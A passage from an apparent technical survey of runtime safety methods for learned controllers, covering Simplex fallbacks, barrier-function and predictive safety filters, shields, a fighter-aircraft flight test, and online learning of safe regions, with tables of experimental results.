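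The result depends on how sharply the path bends, so a separate region was computed for each range of curvature. During operation, the decision module estimates the curvature ahead and uses only the regions that apply. This lets the policy operate in more states than a single region valid for every curvature would allow. Each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at most, which is short compared with the 50 milliseconds between the robot's actions.

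The researchers reversed the main controller's steering to provoke failures. When the decision module looked one step ahead, the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres in 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the proof. The rule was much less reliable once the robot's motion differed from those equations. The table shows the range of the largest deviations across the settings tested on circular paths.

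| Look-ahead | Simulator with wheel slip | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step (0.05 s) | 1.8–3.3 m | 5.4–11.4 m |
| 5 steps (0.25 s) | 1.0–1.2 m | 1.3–2.3 m |
| 10 steps (0.5 s) | 0.7–0.8 m | 0.6–1.1 m |
| 15 steps (0.75 s) | 0.4–0.5 m | 0.4–0.7 m |

The equations leave out wheel slip, limits on acceleration and the delay before the motors respond. Looking further ahead makes the decision module switch earlier, which leaves a margin for these effects. But Jäger and colleagues found a sufficient look-ahead by trial, so the proof no longer covers the real robot. With a look-ahead of 15 steps, the robot stayed within the limit in all 70 interventions. Even if the interventions were independent, the failure probability could still be as high as 4.2% at 95% confidence.

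The researchers also let the decision module choose between two fallbacks, a slow one with a larger region and a fast one that recovers sooner. In the matched simulation, the main controller could then drive up to 0.71 metres from the path before a fallback took over, compared with 0.60 or 0.66 metres when only one fallback was available. On the real robot with a ten-step look-ahead, however, the pair broke the limit in three of 43 interventions, while the single fallbacks stayed within it in all 86 of theirs.

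Finally, they replaced the faulty controller with a neural network trained on recordings of a human driver. With a 12-step look-ahead, the fallbacks intervened three times in three runs on an urban track, for about a second at most. The robot stayed within 0.41 metres of the path, excluding the start and end of each run.

### Handing control back

In early versions of Simplex, the fallback stayed in control until someone re-enabled the other controller. Returning to that controller automatically lets the mission continue, but returning as soon as the rule permits can cause rapid switching between the two.

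The running example shows this at a gain of 2.2. From 0.70, the rule lets the policy take two steps, to 0.74 and 0.828, before the fallback takes over. Four full pushes bring the plant to 0.708, where the rule permits the policy again. The policy moves the plant outwards, and control switches nine more times before the plant happens to land at 0.647, inside the policy's region. If the fallback instead keeps control until $|x|$ is below 0.6, it needs only one more push, and the policy then settles the plant by itself.

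Jäger and colleagues return control to the learned policy only once the robot is inside the small region from the first stage of their proof. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2020) proposes two other rules. The decision module can simulate the policy for a number of steps and return control if the policy would not trigger another switch, or it can wait until the plant is a set distance inside the switching boundary. Neither rule affects safety as long as the policy's first action after the return also passes the ordinary check.

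They tested the second rule on a simulated rover that drives to a target among obstacles. The rover has a top speed of 0.8 m/s and brakes at 1.6 m/s², so it needs up to 0.2 metres to stop. They require it to stop 0.2 metres short of any obstacle and add a centimetre for gaps between its sensors. At top speed, the fallback therefore has to start braking when the nearest obstacle is 0.41 metres away. Control returns to the network only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away.

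The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs. While it was in control, the system retrained the network, penalising actions that would have led outside the fallback's region. Phan and colleagues then tested the network alone from 1,000 starts. The number of runs in which it proposed such an action fell from 100 to 8, and the number that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. The Simplex guarantee still holds after retraining, because the guarantee depends only on the fallback.

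They also simulated an artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. No action can remove insulin from the body, so the strongest response to an overdose is to switch off the pump. A state is recoverable if switching off the pump now would keep blood glucose from falling below 4 mmol/L. The researchers deliberately undertrained the network, which then reached an unrecoverable state from all 1,000 test starts. After 61 retraining updates, it never did. This fallback protects only against low glucose, because glucose can rise above the upper limit of 11 mmol/L without insulin.

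### Filters that correct each action

A safety filter changes the policy's action by as little as safety requires, instead of handing over to another controller. One common design uses a control barrier function $h$. At each step, the filter solves

$$\min_{u \in \mathcal{U}} \lVert u - \pi(x) \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(f(x,u,w)) \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(x) \ \text{ for all } w \in \mathcal{W}$$

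In the running example, take $h = 0.83 - |x|$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, with the gain again between 2 and 2.2. At $x = 0.75$, $h$ is 0.08 and may fall no lower than 0.04 in the next step, so the next state can be at most 0.79. In the worst case, a gain of 2.2, this takes a push of −0.86, which the filter uses in place of the policy's −0.8. If the actual gain is 2.2, the next pushes are −0.93, −0.96 and −0.98, and the plant approaches 0.83 without crossing it. The plant never returns to the target, because the filter changes the policy's push only as much as safety requires. The Simplex fallback would bring the plant from 0.75 to within 0.1 of the target in three steps.

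For plants that move continuously and respond linearly to the action, the constraint is linear in $u$. The filter then solves a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. However, general solvers do not guarantee an answer within a fixed number of steps, and when they fail, it can be unclear whether a safe action exists.

Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha (2026), in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, solve both problems for a filter with one safety constraint and separate limits on each input. The constraint has the form $a^\top u \ge b$, where $u$ is the vector of inputs. The left side is largest when each input is at whichever of its limits contributes more to the sum, so a safe action exists exactly when this maximum is at least $b$. If a safe action exists and the policy's own action respects the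 input limits, their algorithm finds the best safe action in at most $n$ passes, where $n$ is the number of inputs.

### When no safe action exists

A filter can fail to find a safe action if engineers draw its region too large. Suppose they set $h = 0.9 - |x|$ in the running example. At $x = 0.9$ with a gain of 2.2, staying inside requires a push $u \le -1.08$, but the actuator's limit is $-u \le 1$. Adding these inequalities gives $0 \le -0.08$, which is impossible. *Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems* (2026) generalizes this test. With several inputs and linear constraints, no safe action exists exactly when some weighted sum of the constraints cancels every input and leaves a contradiction.

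Separate safety requirements can also conflict. A car may have to brake hard for an obstacle while a lorry is following too closely for hard braking to be safe, even though the car could satisfy either requirement alone. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) points out that, because of such conflicts, the filter's problem may have a solution in only part of the state space. Engineers therefore have to show offline that every state in the region has a safe action, and that taking it leads to a state that also has one.

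### Planning a way back

Predictive safety filters avoid the need for a large region computed in advance. At each step they look for a whole sequence of actions that ends in a small safe set $\mathcal{S}_f$:

$$\min_{u_0,\ldots,u_{N-1}} \lVert u_0 - \pi(x) \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_k \in \mathcal{C},\quad u_k \in \mathcal{U},\quad x_N \in \mathcal{S}_f$$

Here $x_0 = x$, and each later state follows from the plant's equations. The filter applies only $u_0$ and then plans again. If the policy's action is compatible with such a plan, the filter leaves it unchanged.

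If a known controller keeps the plant inside $\mathcal{S}_f$, a plan at one step guarantees a plan at the next, because the filter can drop the action it has just used and add that controller's action at the end. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) explains that $\mathcal{S}_f$ can therefore be small and simple, while planning enlarges the region in which the filter works. In the running example with a known gain of 2.2, the set $|x| \le 0.5$ and three planned steps are enough to cover $|x| \le 0.80$.

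Planning ahead adds computation during operation. For a plant with two inputs, planning 20 steps ahead means choosing 40 numbers at each step instead of two. If the plant is nonlinear, the problem may also have many local solutions, and the time a solver needs is hard to bound. Model predictive shielding is a variant that needs less computation. It simulates one fixed backup controller after the policy's proposed action and accepts the action if the simulated path is safe.

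The filter therefore restricts the policy more when the backup is less capable, a problem that *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) calls "safety evaluation on backup". For example, if the policy would steer round an obstacle but the backup can only brake, the filter rejects the approach as soon as braking could no longer prevent a collision.

Computing sets of possible paths on board can be even slower. In *A Verification Framework for Certifying Learning-Based Safety-Critical Aviation Systems*, Baheri, Ren and colleagues (2022) propose monitoring where a drone could be over the next 5 to 20 seconds. They consider this too computationally demanding to work out in flight, so they would store the possible changes in position offline for each range of speed and acceleration. The drone would then look up the relevant entry and add it to its current position.

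### Shields

A shield applies a similar idea to tasks with a finite set of states and actions. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a program computes offline the probability that each action in each state eventually leads to a violation. During operation, the shield either restricts the policy to actions below a risk threshold or replaces actions above it. If every action in a state exceeds the threshold, the shield allows the least risky ones, so the system can keep acting but at a higher risk than its designers accepted.

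The shield that prevented all collisions in the navigation task required a lot of computation because it checked every action. Corsi and colleagues reduce this by proving offline where the policy is safe without the shield. They divide the policy's inputs into small boxes, use sampling to guess which boxes are safe, and prove the guesses with a verifier. The shield runs only in the remaining boxes. One task had about 60,000 of these, and checking whether the current input was in one took significant time, so the researchers merged them into fewer, larger groups.

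### A flight test with a fighter aircraft

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a filter on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses for research. Their backup is a level 180-degree turn. The filter simulates this turn from the aircraft's current state and calculates $h_I$, the smallest safety margin along the way, which also counts whether the aircraft completes the turn. It then blends the two commands:

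$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta h_I}$$

where the constant $\beta > 0$ sets how quickly control shifts. Far from any limit, $\lambda$ is close to 0 and the pilot has full control. At the edge of the safe region $\lambda$ is 1 and only the backup acts. Blending avoids both abrupt switches and an optimisation at every step. It needs care, though, because a mixture of two safe actions can be unsafe. Half of a left turn and half of a right turn leads straight into the obstacle that both would avoid.

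The researchers completed 14 test points over five flights in September 2024. A human pilot gave the commands and tried to break the limits. In one test, the filter kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to fly through both boundaries. In others, it turned the aircraft away from restricted airspace.

The aircraft exceeded its limit on load factor, the g-force on the pilot, by fractions of a g. The filter capped the commanded load at 4 g. That would have been enough if the aircraft had followed commands without overshooting, as the simplified model assumed. The aircraft also bobbed up and down near the altitude limits as $\lambda$ rose and fell. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced this by giving the backup more control, but they chose to preserve the pilot's control.

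Learned policies have flown the same aircraft under a different arrangement. According to The Air Current, engineers installed the machine-learning models without changing the aircraft's older system of "safety trips", which monitors more than 200 limits. Edwards Air Force Base reports that safety pilots on board could also disengage the AI but never had to.

### Corrections that lead the policy astray

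A filter changes the closed loop, so it can push a policy into states its training did not prepare it for. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, observed this with diffusion policies, which generate a short sequence of actions by gradually refining random noise. In one task, a robot arm sorted blocks while a person reached into the same space. A barrier-function filter steered the arm away from the person's hand, often to positions absent from the training recordings, and the policy struggled to continue from there.

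Their alternative slows or stops the arm without changing its path. The filter turns the planned actions into a smooth trajectory and keeps a verified stopping manoeuvre ready. Up to a thousand times a second, it computes everywhere the arm and the person could be during the next short stretch of motion and the stop after it. If the two might touch, the arm carries out the last stopping manoeuvre that passed the check. The policy receives camera images and joint angles but no speeds, so slowing the arm doesn't make its inputs unfamiliar.

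| Sorting with a person present | Task success | Computing time per check |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 77%, with violations in every run | – |
| Barrier-function filter | 43% | 0.64 ms |
| Braking along the path | 80% | 0.20 ms |

Two of the other tasks, including feeding a person with a fork, allow gentle contact. Across all the real tasks, the policies succeeded in 80% of runs with the braking filter, and Römer and colleagues measured no violations. Without the filter, the policies succeeded in 79% of runs, but every run broke a safety limit. The guarantee assumes limits on how fast a person can move and on the measurement errors. Braking works as a fallback only because a stationary arm is safe, whereas an aircraft in flight cannot safely stop.

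### Recovering a driving policy

A fallback for a car would ideally return it to a state that the original policy can handle. Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, trained a neural network to do this. They leave the original policy $\pi$ unchanged and add a correction $\delta$ that a gate $g$ switches on or off:

$$\pi_r(x) = \pi(x) + g(x)\,\delta(x)$$

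One network estimates whether the original policy will stay safe if it continues from the current state, and another estimates whether the car can still get back to a state where it would. The gate opens when the first estimate falls below 0.3 and the second is at least 0.1. It closes when the first rises above 0.9. The gap between 0.3 and 0.9 prevents rapid switching, as the delayed return does in the running example.

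Their target is narrower than the full recoverable set. For example, on a simulated motorway, some positions on a slip road are safe under other policies, but a vehicle there cannot return to the states where the original policy works.

In one simulated scenario based on recorded traffic, a vehicle enters the car's path from the side. The first estimate falls below 0.3 after 9.0 seconds, and under the original policy the cars collide at 14.1 seconds. Under the corrected policy, the car speeds up slightly in three bursts totalling 2.1 seconds and passes safely. Removing either of the first two bursts causes a collision, while removing the third only reduces the smallest gap between the vehicles from 53 to 45 centimetres.

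Guan and Li tested the method on 1,708 simulated scenarios and compared it with retraining the whole policy on the same unsafe cases.

| | Gated correction | Retraining the whole policy |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe scenarios made safe, of 244 | 117 (48.0%) | 111 (45.5%) |
| Safe scenarios that stayed safe, of 1,464 | 1,451 (99.1%) | 871 (59.5%) |

The reported 48% reduction in safety incidents excludes the 13 scenarios that the correction made unsafe. With those included, the total fell from 244 to 140, or by 43%. In the originally safe scenarios, the gate was open only 1.2% of the time.

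The method guarantees safety if both sets are exact and each disturbance leaves the car in one of them. However, both sets are neural network estimates with no proven error bound. The 127 scenarios that remained unsafe may therefore include some in which the car was already beyond recovery and others in which the networks misclassified the state or the correction was too weak.

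## Revising the region while the system runs

A region set before deployment may leave out states that the policy handles well, so that a fallback interrupts it unnecessarily, or include states that a heavier load has made unsafe. Measurements from operation can correct both errors. Enlarging the region is riskier than shrinking it, because it requires a judgement about states the plant has not yet visited.

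### Growing the region from inside

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, enlarge a region of attraction step by step without leaving it. They write the plant's response $f$ as a known model plus an unknown error $g$, and estimate the error with a Gaussian process. This statistical model gives a prediction and a standard deviation at every point. The standard deviation is small near past measurements and grows with distance from them. After $n$ measurements, the method assumes that

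$$|f(x,u) - \mu_n(x,u)| \le \beta_n\,\sigma_n(x,u)$$

for all states and actions, where $\mu_n$ is the prediction, $\sigma_n$ the standard deviation and $\beta_n$ a factor that sets the width of the error bars.

The next step is a Lyapunov check under the worst plausible dynamics. If the energy $V$ changes by at most $L_V$ per unit of distance, the energy after one step is at most

$$\overline{V}_n(x,u) = V(\mu_n(x,u)) + L_V\,\beta_n\,\sigma_n(x,u)$$

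The certified region is the largest level set in which the worst-case next energy is below the present energy $V(x)$ at every state. The algorithm then chooses the most informative experiment, which is the state and action with the widest error bar on the next energy. It considers only experiments that start in the region and whose worst-case next state is also in it. The new measurement narrows the error bars nearby, so the next check can certify a larger level set.

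The running example can illustrate this with a simpler kind of error bar. Suppose engineers know that the model is exact at 0 and that its error changes by at most 0.3 per unit of $x$, with the negative side a mirror image. The error is actually zero everywhere, so the policy's true boundary is 0.8. Before any measurement, the worst-case next state is $2x - 0.8 + 0.3x$, which is smaller than $x$ only when $x$ is below about 0.615. The engineers then measure no error at 0.60, so the worst case beyond that point becomes $2x - 0.8 + 0.3(x - 0.60)$, and the boundary moves outwards.

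| Latest measurement at | Certified boundary |
|---|---|
| None | 0.615 |
| 0.60 | 0.754 |
| 0.75 | 0.788 |
| 0.78 | 0.795 |

Measurements far from the boundary help much less. A first measurement at 0.30 would have moved the boundary only to 0.685. Learning about the boundary requires running the plant near it, where the policy has little room for error. At 0.78 the policy moves the plant to 0.76, and a gust that adds 0.05 during that step would leave it at 0.81, outside the policy's true region.

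Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum with a limited motor. The policy was a network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. Their starting model had too little mass and no friction. The pendulum never fell during learning, and after 50 measurements the certified region was much larger than the initial one and still lay inside the true region.

The check runs on a grid and needs a margin to cover the states between grid points. In the running example, with $V = |x|$, the paper's formula gives a margin of six times the largest distance to a grid point. The energy falls by only 0.01 at 0.79, so certifying up to there takes about 480 grid points. The same spacing with six state variables would take more than $10^{16}$ points. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest an adaptive grid for larger systems. They also note that the computation does not have to run in real time,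 because the last certified policy stays safe to use in the meantime.

### What the guarantee assumes

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every region the idealised algorithm certifies lies inside the true one and no experiment leaves it. This requires an initial policy that works in some small region, a suitable Lyapunov function, full measurement of the state, and known limits on how sharply the plant and the policy respond to changes in their inputs. It also requires error bars that hold everywhere at once. For a Gaussian process, Berkenkamp and colleagues obtain them from

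$$\beta_n = B + 4\sigma\sqrt{\gamma_n + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)}$$

where $\sigma$ bounds the measurement noise and $\gamma_n$ measures how much $n$ measurements can reveal about the error. $B$ is an upper bound on the error's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), a measure of how large and how irregular the function is. Engineers have to supply $B$ before they have seen the function.

If the bound is too low, an experiment can send the plant to a state where it fails. Suppose the error in the running example is zero up to 0.60 but then rises by 1 per unit of $x$, rather than by the assumed maximum of 0.3. The measurement at 0.60 is the same as before, so the algorithm still certifies 0.754, although the true boundary is now 0.70. The next experiment, at 0.75, takes the plant to 0.85, and even a full push from there leaves it at 0.95. A very cautious bound can prevent exploration from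 starting at all. With an assumed slope of 0.5 or more, the worst case no longer brings the plant closer to the target from any state, so the check certifies nothing.

Researchers have seen both failures in safe Bayesian optimisation, which uses similar error bars to tune a controller by trying settings on the real system. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) reports that an invalid norm bound easily leads to safety violations, while a severe overestimate can leave the algorithm stuck. According to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), all known earlier implementations of one popular family of algorithms replaced the formula for $\beta_n$ with a constant, usually 2, which can lead to significant errors even in fairly benign settings. Berkenkamp and colleagues also used 2 for the pendulum. Their error bars then hold with high probability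 at each state separately, but the theorem requires them to hold at all states together.

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) estimates the norm from data and proves safety for the resulting algorithm. It also notes that a limit on the function's slope, used in place of the norm, is about as hard to estimate. Any such estimate still depends on the assumption that unvisited states resemble visited ones, and that assumption failed beyond 0.60 in the example.

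These methods also assume that the plant doesn't change. Berkenkamp and colleagues combine new error bars with all the old ones, so a state once certified stays certified. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025), which narrows down a set of plausible plants, assumes that its safe set never shrinks. If a heavier load lowers the policy's boundary from 0.8 to 0.67, the old measurements still support a boundary of 0.795.

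Random disturbances require further checks. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) adds a state to the region only if the agent can safely reach it from the current region and safely return.

### Learning the region of a radio network

Learning a region online is also useful for systems that nobody can describe with equations. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Causal Online Learning of Safe Regions in Cloud Radio Access Networks*, applied it to a 5G mobile network whose signal processing runs on shared cloud computers. Their region contains control settings, such as the number of processor cores for each base station, rather than states of a plant. A setting is safe if the network meets its requirements with at least 80% probability, so up to a fifth of trials can fail even inside the region.

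The COL method first observes the network without changing anything. Raw logs can be misleading because operators may assign more processors when traffic is heavy, which makes extra processors appear to slow the network down. COL corrects for this with a causal graph, which shows which variables influence which and has 220 variables and 367 links. This produces an initial region and a starting point for a Gaussian process. COL then changes the settings, choosing those inside the current region with the most uncertainty per unit of cost, and updates the region after each trial.

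In a simulation with two settings and a stable load, COL needed about six unsafe trials to learn the region. Two reinforcement learning methods needed more than 60,000 each, although they searched for a policy that uses few resources, not for the whole region. COL's estimate covered 48% of all possible settings on average. By the paper's equations, the true region covers about 45–49%, so the estimate had little or no safety margin. When the load rose during learning, the true region shrank and changed shape. COL then needed about 20 unsafe trials, and its estimate covered 12% of the settings, compared with roughly 20–28% for the true region at full load.

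The test on a real 5G testbed started with 168 hours of monitoring data. For the threshold for moving users between neighbouring cells, the data covered the full range of interest. COL needed almost no unsafe trials there and was about ten times as efficient as a version without the causal starting point. For processor allocation, the data covered only 0.6 to 1.0 cores, while the range of interest was 0.3 to 3. Because there were six allocations to set, the data spanned only about a hundred-thousandth of the possible combinations. COL needed several unsafe trials in this case, and the causal starting point made little difference.

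Hammar and colleagues prove that the estimated region is safe with a chosen probability, which they set to 70% on the testbed. The proof assumes independent samples, but COL chooses each trial based on earlier ones. Their convergence result applies only if the network's behaviour stays constant. They suggest running the trials on a copy of the network, where an unsafe trial doesn't harm customers.

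### Learning the wind in flight

A barrier-function filter can adapt faster because it has to learn only the force acting on the plant, not the whole region. *Online Learning-Enhanced High Order Adaptive Safety Control* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2025) adds a small neural network to the filter on a 38-gram quadrotor. The network learns the difference between a simple model's prediction and the drone's actual motion, and the filter includes this difference in its constraint. The filter runs 100 times a second while training continues separately on the last ten seconds of data.

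The drone had to stay at least a metre from a point while a fan blew across its path at 5 m/s. Its reference path ran inside the forbidden area, so the filter had to correct it constantly. With the filter trained online, the drone spent more time too close to the point than with a filter that ignored the wind, and its worst intrusion was deeper, at about 33 centimetres compared with 19. Pan and colleagues attribute such early errors to a learning delay, since the network's corrections can be wrong until it has data from the wind. After the first minute, the drone followed the boundary more closely with the online filter than with the filter that ignored the wind.

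*Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) adds an error bound to the learned force. The method compares the network's recent predictions with the measured motion and applies conformal prediction to the errors, giving newer ones more weight, to set a limit $D$ on the prediction error. The filter then chooses an action that is safe for every force within $D$ of the prediction. If the network in the running example predicts that wind will add 0.05 to the next state and $D$ is 0.02, the filter allows for up to 0.07. When the wind changes and the predictions get worse, $D$ grows and the filter leaves a larger safety margin.

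The new tests used a stronger wind of 7.6 m/s and a figure-of-eight path past two obstacles, so the two sets of flights aren't directly comparable.

| Flights | Filter | Time too close | Average distance from the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | No learning, ignores wind | 31.1% | 9 cm |
| 2025 | Trained online | 35.3% | 7 cm |
| 2025 | Trained offline on 350 s of flight | 15.9% | 4 cm |
| 2026 | No learning, allows for worst case | 0.06% | 27 cm |
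| 2026 | Trained online, starting after 4 s of data | 1.43% | 18 cm |
| 2026 | Trained online, starting after 20 s of data | 0.38% | 16 cm |
| 2026 | Trained offline on 150 s of flight | 0.41% | 14 cm |
| 2026 | Trained offline on 300 s of flight | 1.38% | 12 cm |

In 2026, learning let the drone fly closer to the obstacles, but the filter without learning had the fewest violations. Waiting for 20 seconds of data before using the network made online training about as safe as the shorter offline training. The longer offline training brought the drone even closer to the obstacles and caused more violations.

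The formal guarantee is weaker than these flight results might suggest. In flight, the error bound was meant to contain the true force 90% of the time. That target applies to each moment rather than to a whole flight, so at 100 decisions a second the force could be outside the bound about ten times a second. In simulation, Pan and colleagues chose a target of only 60% because a higher one made the filter too cautious at the start, and even that target wasn't met for roughly the first ten seconds. The simulated robot still never collided, since a force slightly outside the bound need not cause a collision.

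The drone also used an approximate error bound, which estimates the force from changes in measured speed and position. A version without this approximation kept the simulated robot seven to eight times as far from a single obstacle during online training.

### Repairing a policy and its certificate

A certificate for one set of policy weights doesn't cover another. Van Hamersveld and colleagues avoided this problem by freezing their drone's policy. Berkenkamp and colleagues recompute the region after every policy update and can return to the previous policy if the region has shrunk.

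Violations recorded while the system runs can show what needs retraining. In *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024) start with a policy and a neural barrier function for a plant whose equations are unknown. Their monitor records every state where the plant is unsafe or the barrier function breaks one of its conditions. They then retrain both networks on those states.

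Monitoring the certificate reveals a problem before the plant fails. Suppose the running example has a faulty barrier function $h = 0.9 - |x|$, which must keep at least half its value at each step. The policy moves $x$ from 0.85 to 0.9, so $h$ drops from 0.05 to 0, below the required 0.025. The monitor records this violation after the first step, but the plant doesn't exceed the limit of 2 until the fifth.

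Yu and colleagues tested this on a simulated delivery drone with eight state variables, flying among 1,024 other drones. They monitored 1,000 runs and evaluated each repaired policy on 50 more.

| Retrained on | States recorded | Time at a safe distance | Time the barrier's one-step condition held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original policy) | – | 93.99% | 45% |
| Unsafe states only | 878 | 96.61% | – |
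| Unsafe states and certificate violations | 548 | 99.13% | 91% |

Using the certificate reduced unsafe time from 6% to 0.9%, with fewer recorded states than the simpler monitor. But the repaired barrier function still violated its one-step condition 9% of the time, so it doesn't prove any region safe. Yu and colleagues offer no guarantee for the repaired policy and acknowledge that it could be worse than the original, though they never saw this happen. They recommend starting from a policy that is already safe at least 90% of the time. Outside simulation, some of the recorded states would be real near-misses or collisions.

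### Keeping updates inside a safe set of weights

Engineers can also prove in advance which changes to the policy are safe. In the running example, the policy has two adjustable numbers, the slope of 1.5 and the cut-off of 0.8. Every policy with a slope between 1 and 2 and a cut-off between 0.7 and 0.9 keeps the plant within $|x| \le 0.7$, so engineers can retrain the policy within these ranges without a new safety proof. If an update would lower the cut-off to 0.65, the training program sets it to 0.7 instead.

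*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) bounds a neural network's outputs over a range of weights, just as a verifier bounds them over a range of inputs. It uses these bounds to look for the largest box of weights in which the policy always ranks a safe action first. After each training step, it moves any weight that has left the box back to the nearest edge.

The proof uses the policy's action probabilities because they give a smooth condition that training methods can work with. If a state has three safe actions, their probabilities must add up to more than 3/4. At least one safe action then has a probability above 1/4, and every unsafe action has a probability below 1/4, so the most probable action is safe.

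The researchers first trained policies to cross a four-by-four grid with holes in it, then retrained them for a grid with the holes in different places. All three retraining methods in the table always succeeded on the new grid. The table shows how often the retrained policies still avoided the holes on the original grid.

| Retraining method | Safe runs on the original grid |
|---|---|
| No restriction | 10% |
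| Penalty for changing important weights | 60% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% |

The guarantee covers only the original task, not the holes in the new grid. It also requires a finite list of states with every unsafe action labelled, which isn't available for a drone or a car. A useful policy for the new task may lie outside the box. On an eight-by-eight grid, performance on the new task dropped slightly. The interval bounds also become looser as networks get deeper, which makes the box smaller.

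### Approving a region that will change

The aviation guidance described earlier calls for developers to declare an operating domain and provide evidence that the system works within it. If the region grows in service, they have no final boundary to declare, so assessors would have to approve the rule that changes the region and the assumptions behind that rule, such as the norm bound $B$.

A more limited kind of learning allows engineers to complete every proof beforehand. In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019), they prepare a set of possible models at design time, each with its own controller conditions and safety proof. During operation, the system takes only actions that are safe under all the remaining models, and drops any model that the measurements contradict. It can also choose actions that help rule out models.

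Suppose the gain in the running example could be 2, 2.1 or 2.2. The policy's boundaries for these gains are 0.80, 0.73 and 0.67, so at first the policy may act only below 0.67. A step from 0 doesn't help distinguish the gains, because the models for all three predict that the plant stays there. From 0.6 they predict 0.40, 0.46 and 0.52. If the plant moves to 0.40, only the model with gain 2 remains and the boundary can move to 0.80.

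Assessors could check all three boundaries before deployment, but the approach is safe only if one of the listed models is correct and stays correct. If a heavier load later raises the gain to 2.2, the system still lets the policy start from 0.75. The measurement that reveals the change then comes one step too late to save the plant, as in the fallback example.
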